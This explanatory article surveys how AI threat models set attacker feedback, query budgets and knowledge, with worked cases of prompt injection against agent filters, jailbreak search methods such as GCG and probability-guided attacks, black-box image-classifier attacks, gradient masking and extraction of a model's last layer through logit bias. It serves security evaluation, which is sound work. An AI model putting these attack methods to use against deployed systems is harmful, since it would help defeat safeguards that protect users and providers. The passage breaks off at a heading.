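# Query budgets and feedback in AI threat models: what an attacker is assumed to see and how often they may try

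## What does a threat model say about access, feedback and attempts?

In computer security, a threat model is a statement of what an attacker wants, knows, can change and can observe, and what resources they have. AI researchers write or imply one whenever they test whether somebody could deliberately make a model misbehave. They have to decide how much the attacker, human or automated, sees after each attempt and how many attempts to allow. These choices can change the measured success rate from near zero to nearly 100%, even when the target (the system under attack, including any filters and tools around the model) stays the same.

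PIGuard is a filter for AI agents, which are language models that use tools such as email or a bank account on somebody's behalf. It scans the text an agent is about to read and removes sentences that look like planted commands. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested PIGuard on an agent built on OpenAI's small model GPT-4o-mini, using two attacks on the same 389 benchmark cases from simulated banking, workplace-chat and travel tasks. The first attack, a hand-written text that comes with the benchmark, succeeded in none of the cases. In the second, another language model rewrote the planted text over a small number of rounds. It did not know which defence it faced, and after each round it was given only the number of cases that had succeeded. This attack succeeded in 28.0% of the cases.

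Researchers call the hand-written text a static test set, meaning a fixed list of attacks written before the defence under test or without regard to it. The rewritten text is an adaptive attack, which the attacker designs around a particular defence, usually by revising it in response to feedback. Both figures are valid. The 0% is the relevant one for whether PIGuard catches a text already in circulation, and the 28% for what a patient outsider could do with a place to post content and a way to count successes.

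Nor is the difference a fixed correction that one could add to any static score. With Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 in place of GPT-4o-mini, the same two attacks on PIGuard scored 0.0% and 0.8%. With no defence at all around GPT-4o-mini, the adaptive attack did slightly worse than the fixed text, 52.4% against 58.6%. (The rules of the test barred it from falling back on the old text, which a real attacker would simply have done.)

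### The attacks, and how to count success

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered slightly so that a classifier gets it wrong: a photograph of a dog, say, with pixel changes too faint to notice, which the classifier labels as a cat. Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023), in *SoK*, a survey of 164 attacks on image classifiers, write the attacker's task as finding a change δ such that

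f(x + δ) ≠ c(x), with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε,

where f is the classifier, x the original image, c(x) its true label, and ε a cap on the size of the change. Papers often call ε a "budget" too. It has nothing to do with the number of tries.

A jailbreak is an input with which a user gets a model to produce something its developer has forbidden, such as instructions for a weapon. In a prompt injection, a third party plants instructions in content that an agent reads while working for someone else. Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 (the safety report that accompanies the model) gives the example of an email with hidden text telling the agent to forward a month of internal messages. When the owner of the inbox asks for a summary, the agent reads the hidden text and may obey it. A jailbreaker reads every reply, but the attacker who sent the email doesn't see the agent's replies and may never learn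 what happened in most of the inboxes it reached.

Attack success rate (ASR) can mean the share of attempts that succeed or the share of goals on which at least one attempt succeeds, and the two can differ widely. The security-testing company Gray Swan attacked Claude Fable 5.1 in 40 coding scenarios, with 200 attempts at each. Only 9.26% of the attempts succeeded, but at least one attempt succeeded in 31 of the 40 scenarios. A safety classifier rerouted 95% of these requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, which answered them instead. The share of scenarios in which at least one of k attempts succeeds is usually written ASR@k, so the ASR@200 here is 78%.

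### What "black-box" leaves open

An attacker with white-box access can read the target's weights and compute gradients, which show how each small change to the input would affect the output. Anything less is usually called black-box access, where the attacker sends inputs and observes some form of output.

The name covers very different attackers. Four other works can be compared with the one on PIGuard. *AutoPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) searches for many different prompt injections that work on the same agent. *GPT-Red* (2026) describes an automated attacker from OpenAI. *AttriGuard* (2026) presents a defence for agents and an attack to test it, and *Diagnose Before You Refine* (2026) presents a jailbreak method. None of the attackers in the table below can read the target's weights.

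| Attacker in | Knows | Sees after a query | May try |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues | General families of defence, not the one in use | The number of successes | A small fixed number of rounds |
| Damianakis and Psounis | The user's task, not the defences | Success or failure, and a transcript of the agent's visible actions | Up to 529 times per scenario |
| *AttriGuard* | A description of the defence | Which tool calls the defence blocked, sometimes its intermediate signals | 200 times per case |
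| *GPT-Red* | Limited aspects of the agent's run and surroundings | Sometimes the agent's whole run, often the probability of each token | A limited number of times |
| *Diagnose Before You Refine* | General jailbreak techniques | The text of the reply | *B* times |

*Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2018) objected that the typical black-box attacker could see the classifier's full output on as many inputs as they liked, which real services seldom allow. It replaced this attacker with three weaker ones: one with few queries, one who sees part of the output, and one who sees only the label. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) still sorts attackers by position, knowledge, goal and persistence. It counts feedback as part of knowledge and has no separate category for the number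 of queries. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) says every evaluation should state what the attacker knows and can access, and whether the attack needs many queries, because comparisons between defences are otherwise misleading.

Six parameters are worth keeping apart.

- *D*: what the attacker knows of the target's design, above all of its defence.
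- *F*: what each query returns.
- *Q*: the number of practice queries, which the attacker uses to develop an attack on a test account, a copy or a stand-in before turning it on a victim.
- *k*: the number of live attempts, made against the real victim or for the real harmful goal.
- *A*: whether later queries may depend on earlier answers.
- *C*: what a detected query costs the attacker.

A threat model should also cover what the attacker can change, such as a prompt, a web page or a file. This is separate from how often they may change it and what they learn.

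The distinction between *Q* (practice queries) and *k* (attempts at the real target) is the easiest to miss. Suya and colleagues keep the two separate by defining query access as only the queries an attacker may make before sending the final input. In their example of an attacker without query access, a malware author cannot query the victim's malware detector and has to get the file right in advance. Gray Swan's coding test included both practice and repeated attempts. The company trained its attacker on the 40 scenarios against earlier Claude models, then allowed it 200 attempts per scenario against the newer ones.

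Taxonomies can hide practice altogether. Chu classifies GCG, a well-known gradient-guided method for finding text that jailbreaks a model, as a "one-shot" attack. The finished text may need only one live attempt, but Nasr, Carlini and colleagues note in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) that GCG takes 500 steps, with 512 queries at each step, to produce a suffix of 20 tokens (a token is a word or a fragment of one). In the notation above, *k* is 1 and *Q* is 256,000. A query budget, such as the *B* in the table, caps the queries that reach the target, so it covers live attempts and any practice on the target itself, but not practice on a copy.

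Practice queries are harder to distinguish from live attempts in a jailbreak. A user who keeps rewording a request to a chatbot has what they want as soon as one version works, so the same queries serve as both. The provider cannot distinguish them either. *Blacklight* (2020), which proposes a defence for image classifiers against attackers who query repeatedly, points out that a defender who does not know the attack's exact settings cannot tell the queries that build towards an attack from the attack itself.

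*A* does not depend on either count. An attacker with 200 attempts may send 200 texts written in advance, or write each one after reading the previous answer. The Italian research institute AI4I (2026) tried to jailbreak two Anthropic models both ways. Fixed disguises for a forbidden request almost never worked. The strongest adaptive search broke Claude Opus 4.8 on 11.5% of the harmful requests and Claude Fable 5 on 6.1%, and the successes came within the first one or two revisions. So a few queries revised in response to the model's answers can be more effective than a long list prepared in advance.

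Assumptions differ most about *C*, and tests most often leave it unstated. *Blacklight* assumes an attacker who has the resources for millions of queries and, when banned, continues from another address or account. For that attacker, *C* is roughly the price of a new account. Damianakis and Psounis write that every failed attempt is a chance to be caught, and Anthropic makes the same point about its own tests, but in both cases a simulated attacker that fails loses only that attempt. Damianakis and Psounis do cap the number of attempts, but they do so because each one requires a full run of the agent, so the cap reflects the testers' expenses rather than an estimate of how many tries a criminal would get.

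### The access ladder

The possible values of *F* can be ranked by how much information they give the attacker. White-box access gives the most. The attacker computes a gradient and learns in one pass which way to change every pixel of an image.

Score feedback is the next level down, where each query returns numbers, such as class or token probabilities. Suppose a classifier gives a photograph a "dog" score of 0.81, and 0.79 after a small change. The label is still "dog", but the attacker knows that the change helped. With enough such comparisons, the attacker can estimate the gradient that a white-box attacker computes directly.

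With decision feedback, each query returns only a final label, a text, or a notice that the target blocked the input. Both versions of the photograph now return "dog", so the attacker sees no difference between them until a change is large enough to flip the label.

At the lowest level, zero feedback, the attacker prepares and sends the input without seeing any response. They can only practise elsewhere, typically through a transfer attack, which they develop on one system (the surrogate) and then use on another. *Blocking Transferability of Adversarial Examples in Black-Box Learning Systems* (2017) called this setting the blind model. It assumed that the attacker has a limited set of labelled data with the same distribution as the target's training data.

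Each level of feedback covers a range of detail. Suya and colleagues divide the feedback from image classifiers into the label alone, scores for the few most likely classes, and scores for all classes, and they think the middle case matches most commercial services. Decision feedback from a language model can reveal more than a label, since a refusal may be several sentences long. In *Diagnose Before You Refine*, the attacker passes each reply to a separate evaluator and uses its assessment in place of the scores that the target withholds. An agent's transcript reveals still more, since it shows which tools the agent called and what they returned.

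*Query Complexity of Adversarial Attacks* (2020) proposes treating black-box and white-box access as two ends of a single scale, measured by the number of queries. An attacker who could query every input would know the classifier's function exactly. With only a few hundred queries, an attacker learns far less, and how much they learn depends a good deal on whether each answer is a single label or a full table of probabilities.

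Nasr and colleagues, whose adaptive attacks had success rates above 90% against most of the 12 published defences they tried, define three settings. In the white-box setting, the attacker knows the model's architecture and parameters, can observe its internal states and can compute gradients. In the "blackbox (with logits)" setting, each query returns the output scores for all possible classes or tokens. In the "blackbox (generation only)" setting, each query returns only the final text or label. The three settings don't cover an attacker who gets no feedback or one who sees only the top few scores.

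The definitions also leave *Q*, *k* and *C* unspecified. They give no number of queries, do not separate practice from live attempts, and assign no penalty for being caught. Even *F* is less precisely defined than it appears. According to Ma and colleagues, the results of Nasr and colleagues include attacks in which the searching model received the defence's internal scores and the agent's reasoning and tool calls, which falls between the settings. Nasr and colleagues left effort out deliberately, saying that they want to know whether a defence works, not how hard it is to break. That choice suits their purpose, because one reliable attack is enough to refute a claim of robustness. However, the resulting percentages are a poor forecast of success for an attacker with ten live attempts and no view of the agent's reasoning.

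### Knowing the design is not the same as having more tries

The generous assumptions of Nasr and colleagues rest on a rule from nineteenth-century cryptography. Auguste Kerckhoffs argued in 1883 that a military cipher should stay secure even when the enemy knows how it works, as long as the key remains secret. Designs leak, and an army can change a key overnight but cannot replace its cipher after every leak. Applied to AI, Kerckhoffs's principle means that a tester should assume the attacker knows which filter is in place and how its makers trained it, because a defence that depends on keeping its design secret will not work for long.

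The principle sets *D* to its maximum and does not set the other five parameters. Nasr and colleagues also cite Kerckhoffs for ample computing power, but that is a further assumption, and unlimited queries would be another. For example, every thief knows that a bank card's PIN has four digits and therefore 10,000 possible values. With the same perfect knowledge of the design, a thief who guesses at random succeeds 3 times in 10,000 if the machine keeps the card after three wrong guesses, but always succeeds if guesses are unlimited.

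*D* and the query counts vary separately in published tests. The attacker in *AttriGuard* reads a description of the defence and gets 200 evaluations. The attacker against PIGuard knew nothing about the filter and got through by trying repeatedly and using a count of successes.

Computing power and queries are also separate limits on an attacker. Nasr and colleagues argue that a defence offers no real security if a cluster of graphics processors can break it in 24 hours. They are right about computing power, which anyone can rent. But while the 256,000 queries behind a GCG suffix take only processor time on a downloaded model, a hosted service's provider would have all of them in its logs.

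Unlike a thief with a stolen bank card, who cannot practise on a copy of the PIN, an attacker can sometimes practise on a copy of an AI system. If they know that an agent runs on a publicly available model with a published filter, they can often build a close copy of both at home, where failed attempts never lock them out. Knowledge of the design can therefore give an attacker practice queries even when it gives them no attempts on the live system.

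## What did attacks on image classifiers show about access?

Much of what researchers know about how feedback helps attackers comes from attacks on image classifiers, most published between 2016 and 2020. Classifiers suit this question because a tester can test the same classifier against attackers who see gradients, scores, labels or nothing, and count how many queries each needs to cause an error.

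Those counts depend heavily on the images and the goal. MNIST has grey images of handwritten digits, each 28 by 28 pixels, or 784 numbers. CIFAR-10 has small colour images with 3,072 numbers each. ImageNet has photographs in 1,000 classes, and researchers usually resize them to 224 by 224 or 299 by 299 pixels. A targeted attack, which has to produce a particular wrong label, is harder than an untargeted attack, which succeeds with any wrong label. Researchers also measure the size of the change in different ways. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single number in the image, and the ℓ2 norm is the straight-line distance between the original and altered images. Distances below assume pixel values between 0 and 1.

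### Gradients, and how to estimate them from scores

With white-box access, the simplest attack takes a single step. The fast gradient sign method computes how the classifier's error changes with every number in the image, then moves each number by ε in whichever direction raises the error:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇L(x)),

where L is the loss, a measure of how wrong the classifier is. Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats smaller steps of the same kind and pulls the image back within the allowed distance after each one. The Carlini–Wagner attack looks for the smallest change that works. Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017), in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, counted what such attacks cost on ResNet-50, an ImageNet classifier. An efficient one called DeepFool ran the classifier about 7 times per image and computed 37 gradients, and Carlini–Wagner needed 16,000 of each.

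An attacker who sees only scores can estimate the gradient one entry at a time. They raise one number in the image by a small amount h, lower it by the same amount, and compare the two scores:

∂f/∂xᵢ ≈ [f(x + h·eᵢ) − f(x − h·eᵢ)] / 2h,

where f is the score and eᵢ picks out the i-th number. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 numbers, so one gradient costs 301,056 queries, and an attack with a hundred steps would cost 30 million. An MNIST digit needs only 1,568 queries per gradient, which is one reason to be wary of query counts from digits.

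*ZOO* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) made this method practical for photographs of 299 by 299 pixels, where estimating a full gradient would take 536,406 queries. The attack estimates the slope for 128 values at a time, using two queries for each, and updates those values immediately. It also searches for a coarse 32 by 32 pattern of changes and enlarges it to fit the photograph, which reduces the unknowns from 268,203 to 3,072. Against the ImageNet classifier Inception-v3, the untargeted attack succeeded on 88.9% of images within 1,500 rounds, or at most 384,000 queries. A white-box attack succeeded on every image, with changes about a third as large. One deliberately hard targeted attack, which had to make the classifier label a bagel as a grand piano, took 15,227 rounds, or about 3.9 million queries.

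Ilyas and colleagues reduced the cost much further by changing all the numbers at once. Their method, a form of natural evolution strategies (NES), adds random noise u to the whole image, subtracts the same noise from the original, and compares the two scores. For a small noise level σ,

[f(x + σu) − f(x − σu)] / 2σ ≈ u · ∇f,

which is the slope in the direction u. Multiplying this slope by u and averaging over many random directions gives the gradient itself, because independent noise terms cancel out on average. Two queries therefore give a very rough estimate of the whole gradient, where the pixel-by-pixel method gives a precise estimate of one entry.

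One attack estimated each gradient from 50 queries, too few to determine all 268,203 of its components. A rough estimate was still useful because the attacker only needs a direction that raises the target score often enough. In targeted attacks on Inception-v3, with an ℓ∞ limit of 0.05, this method succeeded on 99.2% of 1,000 ImageNet images with a median of 11,550 queries. That is enough queries for 231 rough steps, but only about 2% of the number needed to measure a single gradient pixel by pixel.

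The same attack is harder when the classifier returns only its top label and that label's score, because the attacker can't see the score of a target class that isn't on top. Ilyas and colleagues therefore started from a photograph of the target class and gradually blended in the original image while keeping the target label visible. The median rose to 49,624 queries and the success rate fell to 93.6%. They also attacked Google's commercial image-labelling service this way, which returned a short list of labels with confidence values of uncertain meaning. With a looser perturbation limit of 0.1, the service labelled a picture that still looked like a group of skiers as "dog" with 91% confidence.

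### Labels alone

For the label-only case, Ilyas and colleagues computed a score from labels by adding slight noise to the current image 50 times and counting how often the classifier still returned the target label. An image well inside the target class tolerates more noise than one at its edge. This attack succeeded on 90% of 100 images, with a median of 2.7 million queries. Most of the increase comes from computing the scores, since 50 times the previous attack's 49,624 queries is about 2.5 million.

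Differences this large affect how much an attack costs and how long it takes. In 2018, the image-recognition company Clarifai charged at least $2.40 per 1,000 queries for one of its classifiers, after the first 2,500. At that price, an attack using 11,550 queries would cost about $22, and one using 2.7 million would cost about $6,500. At the 1,800 requests a minute that Google's service allowed in 2019, the smaller attack would take under seven minutes and the larger one 25 hours, if nobody noticed the stream of nearly identical images.

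Brendel and colleagues designed the Boundary Attack for attackers who see only labels. It starts from an image that the classifier already gets wrong, such as random noise, and moves towards the original in small random steps, keeping only those that leave the label wrong. On three ImageNet classifiers, the final changes were between those of two gradient attacks, DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner, in size, so labels were enough to match gradient attacks on quality. The attack used an average of 1.2 million queries per image on ResNet-50, but many of these only refined the result. In one targeted example, after about 10,000 queries the image already looked like a cat to a human while the classifier still labelled it a Dalmatian.

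The Boundary Attack learns little from the steps it rejects. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, used those answers too. Their attack repeats a cycle:

1. It runs a binary search between a misclassified image and the original, to find a point almost exactly on the boundary where the label flips.
2. It sends a batch of slightly altered copies of that point, 100 in the first cycle and more later. It adds up the random directions that keep the label wrong and subtracts the ones that restore the right label. The result points roughly along the gradient.
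3. It steps in that direction, halving the step until the label is wrong again.

The second stage uses the random-direction estimate, but with only a plus or a minus in place of each score difference. This works because the attack samples at the boundary, where about half of all tiny changes flip the label, so every answer is informative. Far from the boundary, the classifier would give all 100 copies the same label.

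The table gives the results on ImageNet. HopSkipJump and the Boundary Attack ran against ResNet-50, the others against Inception-v3.

| Attack | Sees | Goal | Queries per image | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZOO | All scores | Untargeted, ℓ2 | At most 384,000 | 88.9% success |
| NES | All scores | Targeted, ℓ∞ up to 0.05 | 11,550 (median) | 99.2% success |
| NES with blending | Top label and its score | Targeted, ℓ∞ up to 0.05 | 49,624 (median) | 93.6% success |
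| NES with noise counts | Top label | Targeted, ℓ∞ up to 0.05 | 2.7 million (median) | 90% success |
| Boundary Attack | Top label | Untargeted, ℓ2 | 20,000 | Median distance 2.71 |
| HopSkipJump | Top label | Untargeted, ℓ2 | 1,000 | Median distance 9.75 |
| HopSkipJump | Top label | Untargeted, ℓ2 | 20,000 | Median distance 0.84 |
| HopSkipJump | Top label | Targeted, ℓ2 | 20,000 | Median distance 10.95 |
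| HopSkipJump | Top label | Untargeted, ℓ∞ | 20,000 | Median distance 0.007 |
| HopSkipJump | Top label | Targeted, ℓ∞ | 20,000 | Median distance 0.091 |

Spread over an image's 150,528 numbers, an ℓ2 distance of 0.84 is about half a brightness level out of 255, and 10.95 is about seven levels. With the same feedback and number of queries, changing only the attacker's goal changed the distance by more than a factor of ten. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright report that HopSkipJump matched the Carlini–Wagner attack on ImageNet after 10,000 to 15,000 queries, but they compare their untargeted attack with a targeted white-box one. Their own targeted attack did not match it within 25,000 queries.

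Label-only access has been called the most practical threat model, and Brendel and colleagues say that deployed systems rarely reveal scores. Their examples only partly support this, because Clarifai's service did return scores. They withheld those scores from their attack to test the label-only case.

### Transfer from a surrogate

The label attacks above start again with every new image. Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, used their queries to train a surrogate model that they could reuse. They asked the target to label 100 images of digits and trained a small model on the answers. They then used this surrogate's gradients to alter each digit in the way that would most change the surrogate's output, sent the altered digits to the target for labelling, and retrained. The collection doubled each round, to 800 labelled images after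 three rounds and 6,400 after six. Finally, they ran a white-box attack on the surrogate and sent the resulting images to the target.

After 800 queries, a classifier hosted by Amazon mislabelled 96.19% of the 10,000 attack images and one hosted by Google mislabelled 88.94%. Each company's system had trained its classifier on MNIST digits that the researchers uploaded. The same 800 queries served for all the attack images. In the notation of the previous section, *Q* was 800 and *k* was 1, so a cap on attempts per image would not have affected this attack.

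Transfer is less reliable on harder problems. The attacks on Amazon and Google used an ℓ∞ limit of 0.3, six times what Ilyas and colleagues allowed on photographs. Chen, Zhang and colleagues found that in targeted attacks on a CIFAR-10 classifier, transfer from a trained surrogate succeeded in at most 11.48% of cases, while estimating gradients on the target itself succeeded in up to 97.0%. They thought it impractical to train a surrogate for an ImageNet classifier by querying it.

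An attacker can also skip practice queries to the target by using models that other people have already trained. Ilyas and colleagues describe an earlier attack that used a combination of public ImageNet models to make images and then tried them on Clarifai, where 18% of the targeted images worked. The attack relied on almost no feedback from the target. Its low success rate is for a targeted attack on a commercial system, and Brendel and colleagues cite transfer success rates of up to 100% in some other settings.

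### Gradient masking

In the results so far, attackers with more access did better or needed less effort, but tests of defences sometimes showed the opposite. Papernot and colleagues trained a digit classifier to resist changes of up to 0.15 and then attacked it with changes of 0.3. The fast gradient sign method fooled it on 10.12% of images when it used the classifier's own gradients, and on 38.54% when it used a surrogate's, even though the attacker with the surrogate knew less about the classifier.

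The cause is gradient masking, in which a defence removes a classifier's useful gradients but not the inputs that fool it. Defensive distillation, a well-known case, trains a classifier with a setting called the temperature, which softens its output probabilities, and then turns the softening off when the classifier is used. This multiplies the inputs to the final step by the temperature, so the probabilities saturate at 0 and 1 and small changes to the image no longer move them. The defence seemed to work at first, cutting the success rate of gradient attacks from nearly 100% to 0.5%.

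Brendel and colleagues ran the Boundary Attack on distilled classifiers, and it found adversarial examples using only the predicted labels. On MNIST these were about as close to the original images as on undistilled classifiers, and on CIFAR-10 the changes were roughly one and a half times as large. Distillation had therefore made the attack a little harder on CIFAR-10, but far less than the 0.5% attack success rate suggested. Estimating gradients from scores might not have revealed this weakness, because the estimate is zero when the score doesn't change. A label-based attack avoids that problem by searching for the point where the label changes, and a surrogate-based attack avoids it by using the surrogate's gradients.

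Papernot and colleagues also found a case where the defence worked against both attacks. When they trained the classifier on changes of up to 0.3, direct attacks of that size succeeded on 0.91% of images and attacks through a surrogate on 1.31%. The surrogate attacks, which need less access, no longer did much better.

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, all of which were claimed to withstand white-box attackers. Seven relied on masked gradients. Some included steps that have no derivative, some added randomness, and some ran so many computations in sequence that the gradient vanished or exploded. Athalye and colleagues broke six of the seven completely and the other partially, while staying within the threat model that each paper had stated.

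"Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" tested seven defences that masked their gradients, using white-box attacks modified to get around the masking. For a step without a derivative, such as a filter that cleans up the image, the attack ran the filter as normal but computed the gradient as if the filter had left the image unchanged. For a randomised defence, it averaged the gradient over many random draws. The attacks reduced the accuracy of six of the seven defences to 9% or less. A classifier trained on adversarial examples from PGD, a defence that did not mask its gradients, kept an accuracy of 47% on CIFAR-10.

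It is therefore important to distinguish between the access that a threat model grants and the attack that a tester actually runs. An attacker who has the weights can ignore them and run any black-box attack, so extra access can never make the best possible attack weaker. If a black-box attack does better, the tester's white-box attack is failing. Athalye and colleagues list this as one of five warning signs. The others are

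- a one-step attack that beats a repeated one,
- random sampling that finds adversarial examples where gradients find none,
- a success rate that doesn't rise with the permitted change, and
- a success rate below 100% even when any change is allowed.

Other researchers began to treat the list as a test that a defence could pass. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) argues that the five signs do not cover every case, so a defence that shows none of them may still obfuscate its gradients, particularly if it works by adding random noise. Athalye and colleagues had already said that the signs might not catch everything.

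The setbacks mainly affected claims of robustness to white-box attackers. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (2018) called much of the reported progress against these attackers illusory, but accepted that defences had made some progress against black-box attacks. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), Carlini, Athalye and colleagues still recommend white-box evaluation, because robustness to a white-box attacker implies robustness to a black-box one, but not the other way round. However, a low measured success rate for a white-box attack implies a low rate for black-box attacks only if the white-box attack was a good one, and they warn that standard attacks with default settings may simply fail against a new defence.

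Queries can expose what a defender meant to keep secret. If a defence adds the same fixed random vector to every output, an attacker who knows roughly what the output should have been can subtract it from what the classifier returned and recover the vector. Drawing a new random vector for each query avoids this weakness, so a threat model may reasonably assume that the attacker knows only the distribution the vectors are drawn from.

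### AutoAttack

Until 2020, researchers usually chose and tuned the attacks used to test their own defences, and a poor choice made a defence look stronger than it was. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020) introduced AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks with the same settings for every classifier. Two are versions of PGD that set their step sizes automatically and use different loss functions. The third, FAB, also uses gradients and searches for the smallest change to an image that makes the classifier mislabel it. The fourth is a black-box attack that uses only the classifier's output scores.

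AutoAttack counts a classifier as robust on an image only if all four attacks fail. The paper found that some attacks failed badly on certain classifiers, but at least one always worked well. Attacks with similar overall success rates often succeeded on different images, so the combination was stronger than any single attack.

*Square Attack* (2019) introduced a black-box attack that tries random square-shaped changes to an image and keeps those that move the classifier's scores toward a misclassification. The attack doesn't estimate gradients, so masked gradients don't mislead it. On one classifier where masking hindered PGD and other black-box attacks, it brought accuracy close to zero in a single run, while PGD needed many restarts to get comparable results. On another defended classifier, it outperformed the best published white-box attack.

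*Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) reports that the public leaderboard RobustBench listed AutoAttack results for more than 120 defended models. This made defences much easier to compare. But the leaderboard measures worst-case robustness under full access, and AutoAttack includes Square Attack mainly to catch cases where its gradient attacks fail. A provider cannot tell from a model's rank whether an outsider would need a thousand queries or a million to fool it.

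### Query-efficient attacks in 2026

Recent work mostly refines attacks that use scores. Tariolle and Yger (2026), in *Opportunistic Target Selection*, noticed that untargeted attacks waste queries when they only try to lower the correct class's score, because the image drifts between several wrong classes. Their fix switches to a targeted attack on whichever wrong class is ahead early on. In 4,500 runs on five ImageNet classifiers, it raised success rates by up to 27 percentage points and, on ResNet-50, cut the average number of iterations by 43%. It did not help attacks that already compare the correct class with its strongest rival. The gain comes from fixing an inefficient objective, so the 43% reduction does not apply to every earlier query count.

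*STROKE* (Gupta, Pandya and colleagues, 2026) lets the attacker change the image visibly, covering a nominal 1% to 2% of it with plain rectangles, and reports high success rates with few queries. The small number of possible rectangles makes the search easier, but its query counts are not comparable with those for attacks that add faint noise, because the rectangles are visible.

*Discovering Natural Transformation Vulnerabilities in Black-Box Vision Models* (2026) describes a growing group of attacks that combine transfer with feedback. The attacker first uses a surrogate or an image generator to learn which kinds of change tend to work, then adapts them by querying the target. The reported query count can be low because the attacker did much of the practice on the surrogate or generator.

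Researchers also disagree about which feedback is more dangerous. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) concentrates on score-based attacks because they are generally stronger than label-based ones and harder to defend against. Brendel and colleagues argued in 2017 that label-based attacks are harder to stop, since simple defences such as masking don't affect them. Scores carry more information per query, as the counts on ImageNet show, but a defender can distort them without changing the label. An attacker who receives scores can also use the labels alone, so a defence that only confuses the scores doesn't increase the number of queries that attacks such as HopSkipJump need.

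## How much does a language model's response tell a jailbreaker?

An image classifier returns a label and perhaps some scores, whereas a language model returns text, and the service around it may add token probabilities, a reason for refusing, or a notice that a filter was triggered. From most to least informative, the possible feedback to a jailbreaker is gradients, token probabilities, the full text of an answer, the model's own comparison of two inputs, a refusal, a notice of a block with no explanation, and no response. Only gradients require access to the weights. A provider that runs the model on its own servers largely decides how much of the rest to offer.

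### Gradients

Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, introduced GCG, the gradient-guided attack mentioned earlier. It adds a suffix of 20 tokens to a forbidden request and searches for tokens that lower the loss

L = −log p(y | x, s),

where x is the request, s is the suffix, and y is an opening in which the model agrees to help. A low loss means that the model is likely to start its answer that way, and a model that has started to comply usually continues.

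Gradients help less here than on images because text can't be changed in small steps. An attacker can change every pixel of a photograph by a fraction of a brightness level, and the gradient predicts the effect of such small changes well. A token can only be replaced by another whole token, and the gradient predicts the effect of that larger change only roughly. GCG therefore uses the gradient only to shortlist replacements. It then runs the model on 512 of them, keeps the best, and repeats. Over 500 steps, this takes the 256,000 evaluations mentioned earlier. The image attack DeepFool needed about 7 evaluations, along with 37 gradients.

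The 256,000 evaluations produce a suffix for one request on one model. To find a suffix meant to work on many requests and models, Zou and colleagues used 25 requests and four models at once, which at the same settings takes up to 25.6 million evaluations.

Out of 100 harmful requests, GCG got Vicuna-7B to comply with 99 and Llama-2-7B-Chat with 56. Both are small open models from 2023. In a harder test, which required the model to produce an exact harmful sentence, GCG succeeded for 88% of the sentences on Vicuna and 57% on Llama-2. AutoPrompt, an older method, reached 25% and 3% with the same kind of gradient and the same number of evaluations. The main difference is that AutoPrompt picks one position in the suffix before it tests replacements, while GCG tests replacements across all positions. Two other gradient-based methods produced none of the sentences. White-box access to a language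 model is therefore much less useful without a good search method.

### Token probabilities

An attacker without the weights can still compute the loss if the service reports the probability of each token. They no longer have the shortlist of replacements, but they can tell whether a replacement helped. In *Black-Box Optimization of LLM Outputs by Asking for Directions*, Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2025) ran an attack of this kind on 50 harmful requests. It succeeded on all 50 against GPT-4 Turbo and two Llama 3.1 models, and on 56% against GPT-4.1 mini.

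Providers have differed in how many token probabilities they return. *Fun-tuning* (Labunets, Pandya and colleagues, 2025) reports that in early 2025 Cohere and GooseAI returned the probability of every token in the vocabulary, OpenAI returned those of the 20 most likely tokens, and some services returned none. Anthropic's interface for Claude, for example, returned only text.

Model stealing had already given providers a reason to show less. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) recovered the last layer of two OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for under $20. That layer turns the model's internal state, a list of h numbers, into one raw score for each token in the vocabulary. The vocabulary may have 100,000 tokens, while h is only a few thousand. At most h lists of scores can therefore be independent, and every further list is a combination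 of those. An attacker can find h by collecting lists until new ones add nothing, and can then use the same lists to work out the layer itself, up to a change of coordinates. The value of h was 1,024 for ada and 2,048 for babbage. For the larger gpt-3.5-turbo, they recovered only h and estimated that the whole layer would cost under $2,000 in queries.

OpenAI's service showed the probabilities of only the top five tokens, not a full list of scores. It also had a setting called logit bias, which lets developers make chosen tokens more or less likely, for example to keep answers in a fixed format. By changing the bias, the researchers could bring any token into the top five, so the display limit did little to restrict what they could learn. Each query gave them four scores. They also tested a version of the attack that used only the output token, without any probabilities. Its best variant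 needed 3.7 queries per score, so hiding the probabilities made the attack take about fifteen times as many queries but did not prevent it.

OpenAI and Google both changed their services after the researchers warned them. Carlini and colleagues had suggested several limits:

- removing logit bias, or replacing it with a list of banned tokens,
- refusing queries that combine logit bias with probabilities,
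- adding noise to the scores, and
- capping the number of biased queries for any one prompt.

All of them limit what honest developers can do, since developers use the bias to control a model's output and the probabilities to judge how reliable that output is.

It is less clear that showing fewer probabilities stops jailbreakers. On OpenAI's GPT-4o, Zhang and colleagues used the available probabilities to guide a search that raised the success rate of prompt injections from 23.2% to 76.8%. Their results suggest that a short list of top tokens can be enough to guide a search, although Labunets and colleagues thought it was too little. Such a search may work partly because it can follow a few informative tokens, such as the first word of the answer, and doesn't need the whole vocabulary.

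### Loss values from fine-tuning

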